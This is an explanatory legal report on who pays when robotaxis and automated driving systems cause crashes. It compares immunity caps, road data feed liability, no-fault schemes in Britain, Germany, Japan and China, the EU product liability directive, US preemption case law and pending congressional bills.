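Suppose the flooded underpass belongs to the state of Texas, and the passenger's losses come to $1 million. A jury assigns 60% of the responsibility to the robotaxi company for driving into the water and 40% to the state for a drain it knew was blocked. Without special protection for the state, the company would end up paying $600,000 and the state $400,000.

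Under Texas law, however, the state pays no more than $250,000 to one person, and a defendant more than 50% responsible can be made to pay the whole loss, including any part another defendant does not pay. The table assumes that the jury may count the state's fault even when the state is immune.

| Company's fault | State's fault | State's protection | Company pays | State pays | Passenger goes without |
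|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | None | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| 60% | 40% | $250,000 cap | $750,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| 60% | 40% | Full immunity | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 45% | 55% | $250,000 cap | $450,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| 45% | 55% | Full immunity | $450,000 | $0 | $550,000 |

If the state is immune, a company that is more than 50% responsible must cover the state's share of the damages as well as its own. Otherwise, the company owes only its own share, and the passenger bears the loss of the state's share. If the damages are $1 million, a company found 51% responsible owes the full amount, but a company found 50% responsible owes $500,000.

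California has no general cap on compensation from public bodies, but their immunity can still shift the loss to others. Each defendant there can be made to pay all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only its own percentage of the compensation for pain and suffering. If the city were immune and the $1 million consisted of $600,000 in economic losses and $400,000 for pain and suffering, a company that is 45% responsible would pay $600,000 plus $180,000, or $780,000. The passenger would not recover the other $220,000.

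If a court rules that the road was not dangerous, as in *Chowdhury*, the road's public owner may bear no share of the damages. The company would then pay the full $1 million unless someone else was at fault.

The company can bear even more of the losses when the victim is a road worker. Hansen and colleagues explain that the family of a highway worker killed in a Texas work zone could get only workers' compensation from the department and would have to seek the rest of their losses from the company.

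### Who is liable for wrong data?

Road agencies increasingly publish closures as data feeds. The US Department of Transportation helped develop a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, so that one feed can serve every map and vehicle company. Some traffic signals also broadcast their current colour and the time until it changes.

Hansen and colleagues consider a case in which a data feed wrongly shows that the lanes in a work zone have not moved, and a car using it crashes into the zone and kills a worker. They conclude that the department could be liable for injuries to people in the car, because it should have known that the data might be wrong and dangerous. Hiring a contractor to run the feed would not protect the department, though it could sue the contractor for breach of contract. The car's owner would get nothing for the wrecked car, because this type of claim excludes property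 damage.

The example assumes that the car's owner reasonably relied on the data, which is the hardest part to prove. If a feed lists a lane as open but the road is full of cones, a careful driver follows the cones. A company's claim would be much stronger if the car could not have detected the mistake, for instance, if the feed gave the wrong height for a low bridge around a bend.

How the old statutes apply to data is also unclear. Texas waives immunity for injuries caused by the condition or use of "tangible personal property", and its courts have not decided whether electronic data can qualify. The researchers suggest that the department ask for a law that excludes data. This would protect the department, but injured people would be worse off if the department had replaced a sign with an electronic message.

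Older cases suggest that a public body must take care once it invites people to rely on its information. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did, it had to keep the light working or warn that it was out. The Supreme Court of California held in *Teall v. City of Cudahy* that pedestrians have a right to rely on traffic signals, and that misleading ones create an unreasonable risk. A signal that broadcasts green while its lamp shows red seems just as misleading to a car. But the car also has cameras, so its company would have to explain why the car ignored the red lamp.

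Private map suppliers have less protection. In 1973 a cargo plane crashed in Alaska, killing six people. The crew had used a chart made by Jeppesen, which had accurately copied a faulty landing procedure from the federal government. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a federal appeals court held that the chart was a product and that Jeppesen could be strictly liable for it, even though the mistake was the government's. A court could treat a robotaxi map the same way. A supplier that copies a city's feed should therefore check it, or at least get the city to promise to share the cost of mistakes, though many public bodies would refuse.

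The Texas A&M Transportation Institute advises agencies to publish data with a user agreement or a warning that it may be inaccurate. No court appears to have tested such a disclaimer for road data. It would probably work best against a company that accepted it, by making it harder for that company to recover its own losses from the agency. Passengers and road workers never agreed to the disclaimer, so it should not by itself defeat their claims. It could help their claims against the company, because it shows that the company knew it had to check the data.

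A general warning also does little for safety because it doesn't identify which of 500 closures is doubtful. The Work Zone Data Exchange has fields that show whether someone has verified a closure's location and start time. A car could slow down earlier for an unverified closure, and a court could see what the agency had vouched for. Legislators could protect agencies that fill in these fields honestly and correct mistakes quickly. Without that protection, an agency's lawyers may decide that it is safest not to publish a feed.

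## How would the same crash be decided in different countries?

Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger through a city at 11 pm, within the speed limit and in the correct lane. It swerves around an object of a kind that no company has ever recorded and hits a cyclist who was riding lawfully with lights on. Nobody finds out who left the object there. The cyclist's losses are equivalent to £1 million, nearly all for care and lost earnings.

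The operator owns the taxi and runs the service, a separate manufacturer built the car and its ADS, and an insurer covers the operator. In Germany and Japan, and in Britain once its law fully applies, the cyclist would be compensated without proving that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. China would probably reach the same result, though the wording of its law leaves some doubt. In these countries, the strange object matters mainly afterwards, when the insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. In the US, the cyclist would have to prove that carelessness or a defect explains how the taxi responded to the object before being compensated.

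### Britain

In 2018 Britain passed a law that makes the motor insurer liable when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The relevant part of the Act, *Automated vehicles* (2022 text), defines "driving itself" as operating in a mode in which nobody controls the vehicle or needs to monitor it. The insurer is liable even if the vehicle only partly caused the accident. The cyclist does not have to show a defect or carelessness, so proving that the object was new does not help the insurer.

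The Act sets no limit on compensation for injuries. For property damage, the limit is the same as for ordinary compulsory insurance, £1.2 million per accident.

The object could affect the award if the cyclist was partly to blame, for instance for riding without lights. The court would then reduce the award, and under the Act it must treat the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault. The insurer could argue that swerving around an object nobody had ever seen was hardly a fault, so the cyclist should bear more than the usual share. If that argument raised the cyclist's share from 20% to 40%, the award would fall from £800,000 to £600,000.

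The insurer must pay the cyclist even if the operator failed to install an update it knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer can then recover the money from the operator, as far as the policy allows.

After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to the cyclist. But its claim is no stronger than the cyclist's would have been. It must prove that the manufacturer was careless, or that the taxi was defective under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The 1987 Act excuses a manufacturer if it could not have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. If this defence succeeds, the insurer bears the loss.

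The 2018 scheme covers only vehicles on a government list, and the government does not appear to have listed any yet. The 2024 Act will replace the list with its own authorisation procedure. Until then, someone hit by a self-driving taxi in a passenger pilot would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also protects some people from prosecution. A "user-in-charge" is someone in the vehicle who is able to take control but is not controlling it. With some exceptions, that person is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives. The taxi's passenger cannot take control and so is not a user-in-charge. The protection covers only criminal offences, so it does not affect the cyclist's claim for compensation.

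### Germany

Germany already made the keeper of a motor vehicle liable regardless of fault, so it did not need a new liability scheme for driverless cars. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle on their own account, which here means the operator. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, last amended May 2026), Germany's road traffic act, requires the keeper to compensate anyone injured in the operation of the vehicle. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a publication of the parliament's research service.

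The keeper's main defense is force majeure. According to *StVG-Schema*, a teaching outline by the law professor Bezzenberger (2007), the event must be completely foreign to the operation of the vehicle, and human insight and experience could neither have foreseen nor prevented it.

The operator would argue that the object meets this test because it came from outside and nobody had ever seen one. But objects often lie on roads, so even a strange one is an ordinary traffic risk. Also, it was the taxi that hit the cyclist, because of a decision its own software made. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages conclude that faults in a vehicle's automation are generally not force majeure, because they belong to the risk of operating it. According to a teaching sheet from Universität Augsburg, force majeure defences extremely rarely succeed.

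Unexpected software behavior therefore almost certainly does not count as force majeure in Germany, though no German court appears to have ruled on such a case. A meteorite that struck the taxi and threw it into the cyclist would be much more likely to qualify. France is stricter still, because a 1985 law bars drivers and keepers from using force majeure as a defence against road accident victims.

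The novelty of the situation would matter more if the taxi had hit another car. In claims between vehicle keepers, German law still allows the defence of an "unavoidable event", which Parliament abolished in 2002 for claims by cyclists and pedestrians. The keeper and driver must have taken every care that the circumstances demanded, and the defence is not available if a fault in the vehicle's condition or a failure of its equipment caused the accident. A lawyer for the other car's keeper would argue that a bad swerve is such a failure, and the operator would reply that the software worked as designed.

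The keeper's liability without fault is capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage, twice the limits for ordinary cars. One cyclist's losses of £1 million are far below the cap. If the taxi had hit four cyclists with losses of €3 million each, the total would be €12 million, and each would receive €2.5 million. To recover the rest, they would have to prove that someone was at fault or that the taxi was defective.

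The Act exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h, but not while they drive autonomously, so it would also cover a slow driverless shuttle.

The taxi's remote technical supervisor would probably owe the cyclist nothing. The supervisor must decide on manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, switch off the autonomous function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, respond to warnings about the vehicle's condition, and contact the passengers if it stops in a minimal risk condition. The law does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle constantly. In this crash the taxi swerved without first proposing the manoeuvre, so the supervisor had nothing to decide. The cyclist could win a claim against the supervisor only by proving that they carelessly breached one of these duties. A person who activates a Level 3 system in their own car is in a worse position, because the law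 counts them as the driver and presumes that they were at fault unless they prove otherwise.

A German technical rule could help the insurer recover its money. It requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to human life when some harm is unavoidable. If the object threatened only the taxi's bumper, the taxi failed to put human life first when it swerved into a cyclist. If the object threatened the passenger's life, the case is much harder, because the law forbids weighing people against each other by their personal characteristics but doesn't specify whom the car should protect.

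Such recovery is often slow and often fails, according to the Research Services of the German Bundestag, because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. The problem is still mostly theoretical for driverless cars, since no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit in April 2026.

### The European Union's new product liability law

EU countries keep their own rules on who pays after a traffic accident. The EU's main contribution is a shared law on defective products, under which the cyclist or the insurer can bring a claim against the manufacturer. This law, Directive 2024/2853, replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

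Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old law, but the new law explicitly includes it in the definition. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. It cannot use that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. But releasing a better version after the crash does not by itself prove that the old version was defective.

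The starting date will matter for years, because a taxi sold in 2025 stays under the old rules. However, the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and a large software update can count as a substantial modification. Two identical taxis from 2025 could therefore fall under different laws if only one had received such an update. The German bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, has separate sections on substantial modifications and on components and connected services.

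A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The cyclist still has to prove this, but the directive makes it easier in two steps. First, once the cyclist has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. Second, the court must presume that the taxi was defective in any of these cases:

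- The manufacturer does not disclose the evidence.
- The taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances caused the harm.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the cyclist shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

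The cyclist would argue that the swerve was an obvious malfunction because the car drove into a person. The manufacturer would say that the car is meant to avoid obstacles, and that a strange object at night is not an ordinary circumstance. The presumption for complex products looks more promising for the cyclist, who would not have to explain why a neural network made the car swerve.

An insurer that has paid the cyclist takes over the cyclist's rights, so it can use the same rules. This could remove much of the difficulty German motor insurers now have in recovering money from manufacturers.

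A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. That defence would help here only if the law had required the taxi to swerve as it did.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's parliament planned to vote on its law on 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release issued the next day, announced that the law had passed. It was due to cover products placed on the market from 9 December, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). Because a directive does not bind private companies directly, in a country that misses the deadline the cyclist would have to sue the manufacturer under the old national law, and might later have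 a claim against the state for being late.

German business groups opposed parts of the law. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) objected that the law abolishes limits on liability, according to the group's entry in the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages (2026). The old law capped a manufacturer's liability for injuries at €85 million. The chambers of commerce (DIHK) argued in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the disclosure rules conflict with basic principles of German civil procedure and would force companies to produce elaborate records. An ADS manufacturer has less reason to object than most companies, because it already has to keep detailed records for its safety case.

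### When is a defect undiscoverable?

The directive keeps the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the most important defence for events nobody had thought of.

The development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if the defect could not have been discovered with the knowledge available at the time, is narrow. In a 1997 case about the British version, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. But the knowledge must have been accessible. The court's adviser gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read.

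Under the old law, a manufacturer was judged by what anyone could have discovered when the product went on sale. The directive also counts what became discoverable while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer can still update the taxi remotely, it could lose the defence for a crash in July because of a scientific paper published in June. A court might still have to allow some time for an update, since the directive does not specify how quickly the manufacturer must release one.

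The defence also requires that the defect itself was undiscoverable, even if the object was unknown. If the ADS swerved without checking whether the space beside it was free, the defence should fail, because a test with almost any unfamiliar object could have revealed this weakness. The manufacturer has a real chance if the object's surface scattered the taxi's laser light in a way that hid the cyclist from the sensors, and no scientist had ever described the effect.

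An English case from 2001, *A v National Blood Authority*, makes the defence harder still. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which bags. The High Court rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. A cyclist's lawyer could argue that ADS manufacturers are in a similar position, since they know their cars will meet unfamiliar objects and sometimes react badly.

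The manufacturer would answer, fairly, that "something unfamiliar" describes every surprise, so the defence would never apply. The best approach is probably to look at the dangerous behaviour. If engineers knew that an unfamiliar object could make the car swerve without checking, the manufacturer should not escape liability just because the object was new. But if the behaviour depended on an unknown physical effect, knowing that surprises happen would not have helped anyone find it.

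EU countries may exclude the development-risk defence. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, and a few other countries did so for particular products such as medicines or food. The new directive lets countries keep these exclusions and add new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies them. A carmaker could therefore be liable in Finland for a defect for which it would not be liable in Germany.

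Germany has kept the defence. GDV, the German insurers' association, welcomed this. The defence leaves motor insurers with the loss, but GDV's members also insure manufacturers.

### Japan

Japan starts with the operator, as Germany does, but lets it try to prove its innocence. Under the Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955, whoever runs a vehicle for their own benefit is liable for deaths and injuries that its operation causes. The operator escapes only by proving all of the following:

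1. The operator and the driver took due care.
2. The victim or some other person was at fault.
3. The vehicle had no structural defect or malfunction.

The object might help the operator prove the first point, if the operator had maintained the taxi and chosen its route sensibly. The second is difficult because nobody knows who left the object there or whether that person was careless. The third is even harder because the operator would have to prove that nothing was wrong with an ADS that had steered into a cyclist, and it would depend on the manufacturer for most of the evidence. Lawyers often call the result near-strict liability because operators hardly ever prove all three points.

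In 2018 an expert group at the transport ministry recommended keeping this rule for automated vehicles up to Level 4 and making it easier for insurers to recover money from manufacturers. The group also reasoned that a car may have a structural defect if it cannot drive safely when it receives wrong data or loses its connection. The same reasoning would weaken an operator's defense that a strange object caused the crash.

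The cyclist can claim directly from the compulsory insurer, up to fixed limits of ¥40 million for a disability that requires constant care, ¥30 million for a death and ¥1.2 million for an injury that heals. The highest limit is about £200,000, so the operator or its voluntary insurer would have to pay around £800,000. The 1955 Act does not cover property, so the cyclist would have to prove fault under the Civil Code to get a new bicycle.

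The operator or its insurer could then pursue the manufacturer under Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994. The Act covers a car with its software but not software sold on its own. The manufacturer is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered when it delivered the product. Japanese law is much less clear than the new EU directive about defects introduced by a later update, and the insurer might have to prove negligence instead.

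### China

In China, the compulsory insurer also pays first, but only up to ¥180,000 for death or disability and ¥18,000 for medical treatment. National rules for road tests and pilots require at least ¥5 million of cover per vehicle, so commercial insurance would pay most of the cyclist's claim.

Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law governs who owes the rest. If a cyclist or pedestrian was not at fault, the motor vehicle's side must compensate them. If the motor vehicle's side was not at fault, it pays no more than 10%. The article does not make clear which rule applies when neither side was at fault, although Chinese law lets police classify a collision as an accident for which nobody is responsible.

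The difference is large. Suppose the cyclist's losses are ¥9 million, or a little less than £1 million.

| | Cyclist's reading | Operator's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurer | ¥198,000 | ¥19,800, because the limits fall when the vehicle's side is not at fault |
| Operator and its commercial insurer | ¥8,802,000 | ¥898,020 |
| Total | ¥9,000,000 | ¥917,820 |

The cyclist has the better argument. The 10% rule follows a sentence about cyclists and pedestrians who were at fault, so it makes most sense as a limit for cases where they caused the crash. The operator would also have trouble showing that its side was not at fault, because the taxi swerved into someone who was riding lawfully. Still, among these countries' rules on who pays first, this one could cost the cyclist the most if the object was unforeseeable.

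Shenzhen adopted its own regulations for intelligent vehicles in 2022. Under them, when a fully driverless car causes harm for which the vehicle's side is liable, its owner or manager pays and can then claim against the producer or seller if the car was defective. This settles who "the vehicle's side" is when there is no driver, but not the argument about the 10%, because the owner or manager pays only if the law already makes the vehicle's side liable.

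Beijing's regulations on autonomous vehicles took effect in April 2025. They cover matters such as road access, safety management and accident handling, and appear to leave compensation largely to national law.

A manufacturer in China can also use the development-risk defence. Under the Product Quality Law, it is not liable for a defect that science and technology could not have revealed when the product entered circulation. But the Civil Code requires a manufacturer that discovers a defect later to respond, for instance with a warning or a recall, and makes it liable for any further harm if it does not. The defence would therefore be of little use after a second crash of the same kind.

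### The results side by side

In the US, the cyclist usually has to prove a defective design or carelessness under state law, and both depend largely on what was foreseeable. The table assumes that Britain's scheme covers the taxi and that the cyclist was not at fault.

| Law | Who pays first | What the cyclist must prove | Is novelty a defence? | Limit | Who can recover afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
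| Britain | The motor insurer | The taxi caused the crash while driving itself | No | None for injuries, £1.2 million for property | The insurer, from a manufacturer that was careless or made a defective product |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The taxi's operation caused the injury | Almost certainly not | €10 million for injuries, €2 million for property | The insurer, from the manufacturer |
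| EU directive | The manufacturer, if someone sues it | A defect that caused the injury, with help from presumptions | Only if the defect was undiscoverable, and not in countries that exclude the defence | None | The manufacturer, from others who are also liable, such as a component maker |
| Japan | The compulsory insurer, then the operator | The taxi's operation caused the injury | Only if the operator proves all three points | ¥40 million from compulsory insurance, none for the operator | The operator or insurer, from the manufacturer |
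| China | The compulsory insurer, then the operator's side | The taxi caused the injury | Probably not, but the text leaves room for argument | ¥198,000 from compulsory insurance for injuries | The owner or manager, from the producer or seller |
| United States | Often the cyclist's own health insurer | A defect or carelessness | Often, if the event was unforeseeable | Varies by state | Insurers and defendants, from others at fault |

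### Three disagreements behind the results

These laws differ on whether whoever pays first has to be at fault. The case for requiring payment without fault is strongest for rare events. The cyclist gains nothing from the taxi service and cannot insure against failures in its software as cheaply as a fleet operator can. If crashes like this one happen once in 100 million miles and cost £1 million each, the operator could cover them for a penny a mile, or 5p on a five-mile ride.

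Defenders of the American approach can reply that someone should have to find out what went wrong, and that suing the manufacturer ensures this. If an insurer pays and never recovers the money, a manufacturer with poor software may not bear the cost. The German experience gives this objection some weight, since insurers there often fail to recover what they paid. But the remedy is to make it easier for insurers to recover the money, as the new directive does, rather than to leave the cyclist without money for years while a lawsuit establishes whether the software was at fault.

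The laws also differ on who bears a risk that nobody could have discovered. In Germany, Japan and probably China, the cyclist is paid whether or not the development-risk defence succeeds, so the defence only decides whether the operator's insurer or the manufacturer bears the loss. In the US, the cyclist can bear it. Supporters of the defence say that companies cannot price a risk they cannot imagine and would release fewer new products without the defence. That argument is weaker for driverless cars, because a manufacturer can estimate how often its cars will meet new situations even if it cannot predict what those situations will be.

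The defence may also reward secrecy. If one company's taxi has already encountered the object but the company tells nobody, its rivals can still say that the knowledge was not accessible to them. Publishing the safety events that manufacturers must report to authorities would help prevent this by giving every manufacturer access to the same warnings.

Finally, the countries differ on who must produce the data. Britain's 2018 scheme gives the insurer a claim against the manufacturer but no special right to the logs it needs to prove it. The EU directive relies on courts to order disclosure. Shenzhen requires vehicles to record at least the 90 seconds before an accident, including video from inside and outside the car, and to keep the recording for at least 30 days.

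Germany gives injured people the most direct access to the vehicle's data. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's text requires the keeper to store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. Other people can demand this data from the keeper if they need it for a legal claim about the accident. The list of required data includes the taxi's position, speed, sideways acceleration and software version, as well as the commands it received from outside. It does not mention camera images or how the system interpreted its surroundings. The insurer could therefore learn how the taxi swerved but still be unable to show that the cyclist was visible at the time.

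## Does meeting the safety rules protect a company in court?

A US company that meets every federal safety standard can still lose a lawsuit. Under the Safety Act's savings clause, compliance with a standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Common law is the law that courts have developed through cases, and it includes most negligence and product liability rules. EU law similarly excuses a manufacturer only if a legal requirement caused the defect.

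Despite the savings clause, a federal standard can sometimes block a state-law claim, because federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption, and the Supreme Court explained when it applies in two cases about seat belts and airbags.

### Geier and Williamson

In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she argued that this made the design defective. The federal standard required carmakers to put automatic protection in only some of their 1987 cars, and it let them choose between airbags and other devices, such as belts that fasten themselves.

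In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected Geier's claim by five votes to four. The transportation department had wanted carmakers to introduce a mix of devices gradually, because it feared a public backlash against airbags and hoped to learn which devices worked best. Requiring an airbag in every car would have defeated that plan. The savings clause did not help Geier, because the Court held that it leaves in place the ordinary rules on conflicts between federal and state law.

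*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked similar, but the Court reached the opposite result. Thanh Williamson died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. The federal standard let manufacturers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that position. Her family could still sue, because the department had allowed the choice mainly to save money and had no safety reason for wanting some seats to have only lap belts. The Court reasoned that most safety standards involve some judgement about cost, so the savings clause would have little effect if that were enough to block lawsuits.

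A company that relies on a federal standard must show that regulators deliberately left the design choice open and that this choice was an important part of their plan. Showing that the standard permitted the design is not enough. Courts look at the standard's history and the regulator's explanation of it. In both cases, the Court agreed with the federal government's view of whether the lawsuit would interfere with the standard.

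### Would a federal driving standard block a claim?

No federal standard yet covers how an automated driving system (ADS) drives, so a lawsuit over its driving has little to conflict with. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), the Supreme Court let lawsuits over trucks without anti-lock brakes go ahead because no federal standard on such brakes was in force.

The standard that NHTSA is now developing could change this. The table applies the test from *Geier* and *Williamson* to some possible rules.

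| What the federal standard does | What the injured person claims | Would they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests how a car crosses a junction with a dark signal | The car should have stayed out of a closed lane with two cones missing | No |
| Sets a stopping distance | The software decided to brake too late | No |
| Lets a failing car stop in its lane or pull over, because NHTSA wants to compare the two | The car should have pulled over | Probably |
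| Requires a safety case but leaves the method to the manufacturer | The manufacturer should have found a rare hazard | Probably not |

In its proposal for the brake standard, NHTSA separates a car's stopping distance from whether the car brakes appropriately in a given situation, which it calls "an independent question" (quoted in Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026).

The safety case example is the least certain. A manufacturer would argue that regulators let it choose its methods so that the technology could develop, much as they let carmakers choose between airbags and belts. The injured person would answer that NHTSA never considered this hazard, so a verdict would not disrupt any plan the agency had made. If the event was truly unforeseen, the injured person has the better argument. But the manufacturer's argument would be much stronger if NHTSA wrote in its explanation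 of the rule that this freedom was essential to safety.

Compliance can also help a company without blocking the claim. Under Texas and Florida law, courts presume that a product was not defective if it met the relevant government safety standard, though the injured person can try to rebut this. The presumption applies only if the standard addressed the risk that caused the harm, so passing a test with an unlit traffic signal would not create a presumption in a case about a closed lane.

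### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 in February. Under the text in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a manufacturer could not sell an ADS without a safety case supporting its conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to include:

- the hardware, the software and the operational design domain (ODD)
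- the hazard analyses and the criteria the manufacturer used to accept the results
- how the ADS anticipates and responds to any potential crash
- how the ADS meets a list of driving competencies, including responding to school buses and emergency crews.

NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this duty into a safety standard. It could ask to see a safety case but would not approve one before sale, so manufacturers would still self-certify.

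The wording does not clearly cover rare events. The competency on detecting objects and events covers those "likely to be present" near the vehicle in its ODD. A manufacturer could argue that an exploding manhole is not likely to be present anywhere. The duty to explain how the vehicle responds to "any potential crash" is broader, but a court or NHTSA would have to decide how much it adds.

The bill would stop states from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the sale of an automated driving system that has a safety case, or its introduction into interstate commerce. States could also no longer require companies to report serious crashes to them. They would keep their powers over traffic law, vehicle registration and insurance. It is unclear whether California could still bar a fleet from its freeways, because the state would argue that such a ban regulates where cars operate, while the company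 would argue that it partly prohibits their introduction.

The bill also has a savings clause for lawsuits, worded much like the one in the Safety Act. Under *Geier*, such a clause does not stop federal law from overriding state-law claims that conflict with it, so companies could still argue that a particular claim interferes with the federal scheme. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying that a safety case never blocks a claim over a hazard that NHTSA has not addressed.

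The bill has made little progress. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she expected the parties to agree eventually. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others backed the bill, while unions opposed it. The bill does not appear to have had another vote by early December.

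### The wider transport bill and its rivals

Supporters hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that a House committee approved 62 to 2 in May. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported in June that the parties on the committee responsible for car safety still had not reached an agreement.

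The transport bill already has rules for self-driving trucks and other large commercial vehicles that go further on liability than the SELF DRIVE Act. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 commercial vehicle would normally have to "assume and observe duties otherwise applicable to a human driver". This resembles Koopman and Widen's "computer driver", so people hit by a driverless truck could base their claims on what a careful driver would have done. The bill leaves strict liability and existing defences unchanged and does not cover most robotaxis.

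Some members of Congress want to protect companies that meet federal safety standards. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would have changed "does not exempt" in the Safety Act to "exempts" for claims that a company should have exceeded a federal standard. The Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, introduced in both chambers in August, has the same aim. Its Senate sponsor, Deb Fischer, said in a statement in Capitol Releases that some claims would survive, including those for manufacturing defects, broken warranties and failure to meet a standard.

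The list would not help most people injured by driving software, because their claims would usually concern the software's design. For now, the bill would also give robotaxi companies little protection, because they have no driving standard to meet. If Congress passed both the bill and the SELF DRIVE Act, a company could argue that the law required only a complete safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act's savings clause weighs against that argument, and Congress would have to decide whether the clause or the bill prevailed.

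| Bill | Effect on lawsuits | Who supports it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Keeps common-law claims, but courts could still find conflicts | Waymo's industry group | Passed a subcommittee in February |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Gives makers of driverless commercial vehicles the duties of a driver | Both parties in committee, and most of the industry | Passed a committee in May |
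| Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act | Blocks claims that a company should have exceeded a federal standard | Truckers, carmakers and insurers' associations | Introduced in August |

The House committee was divided over liability for ordinary trucks. It voted 36 to 28 to protect truck rental companies that do not fit optional safety equipment, according to a list of amendments compiled by AMPO (2026), an association of regional planning bodies. But it rejected, by 34 votes to 30, a ban on punitive damages over trailer guards that meet the federal standard.

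Democrats won the House in November. Their likely committee chair, Rick Larsen, has said they will not start the transport bill from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Campaigners for safer streets want them to abandon it, partly because they think it would put untested self-driving vehicles on the road. Existing transport programmes run only until 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*), but Congress can extend them again without passing any of the automation rules. All these bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

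### The safety case in front of a jury

Suppose a company writes in its safety case that it expects a nighttime lane closure with missing cones once in 40 million miles and accepts the risk. One of its robotaxis then injures a worker in such a closure. The worker's lawyer can normally use the entry as evidence because the company wrote it, and it proves that the company knew about the hazard.

If the entry is missing, the lawyer can ask why a competent team overlooked something that road crews see regularly.

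Knowledge is usually the more dangerous of the two for the company, because it can lead to punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a 13-year-old boy had been severely burned in a Ford Pinto. The jury heard that Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was weak, and that a cheap change would have reduced the danger. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

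The entry can help the company in court only if it explains why the company accepted the risk. For example, it might show that a more sensitive cone detector would have caused 40 extra rear-end collisions for each injury it prevented. A jury may still disagree, but the company has evidence that its choice was reasonable.

### Does this discourage candour?

Lawsuits affect how companies write. In 2014, after General Motors had been slow to recall cars with faulty ignition switches, the government published a 2008 company training presentation that told employees to avoid 69 words and phrases, including "defect" and "deathtrap". Avoiding such words may make it harder for engineers to warn colleagues about defects.

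It is less clear that companies stop looking for hazards. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to keep routine safety reviews out of a lawsuit, partly because it thought companies had good reasons to carry them out anyway. Robotaxi companies also need hazard lists to develop their software, and regulators increasingly require them. Speculative entries are most at risk, because an engineer with a hunch about an odd combination of glare and wet cones can easily leave it off the list without anyone noticing.

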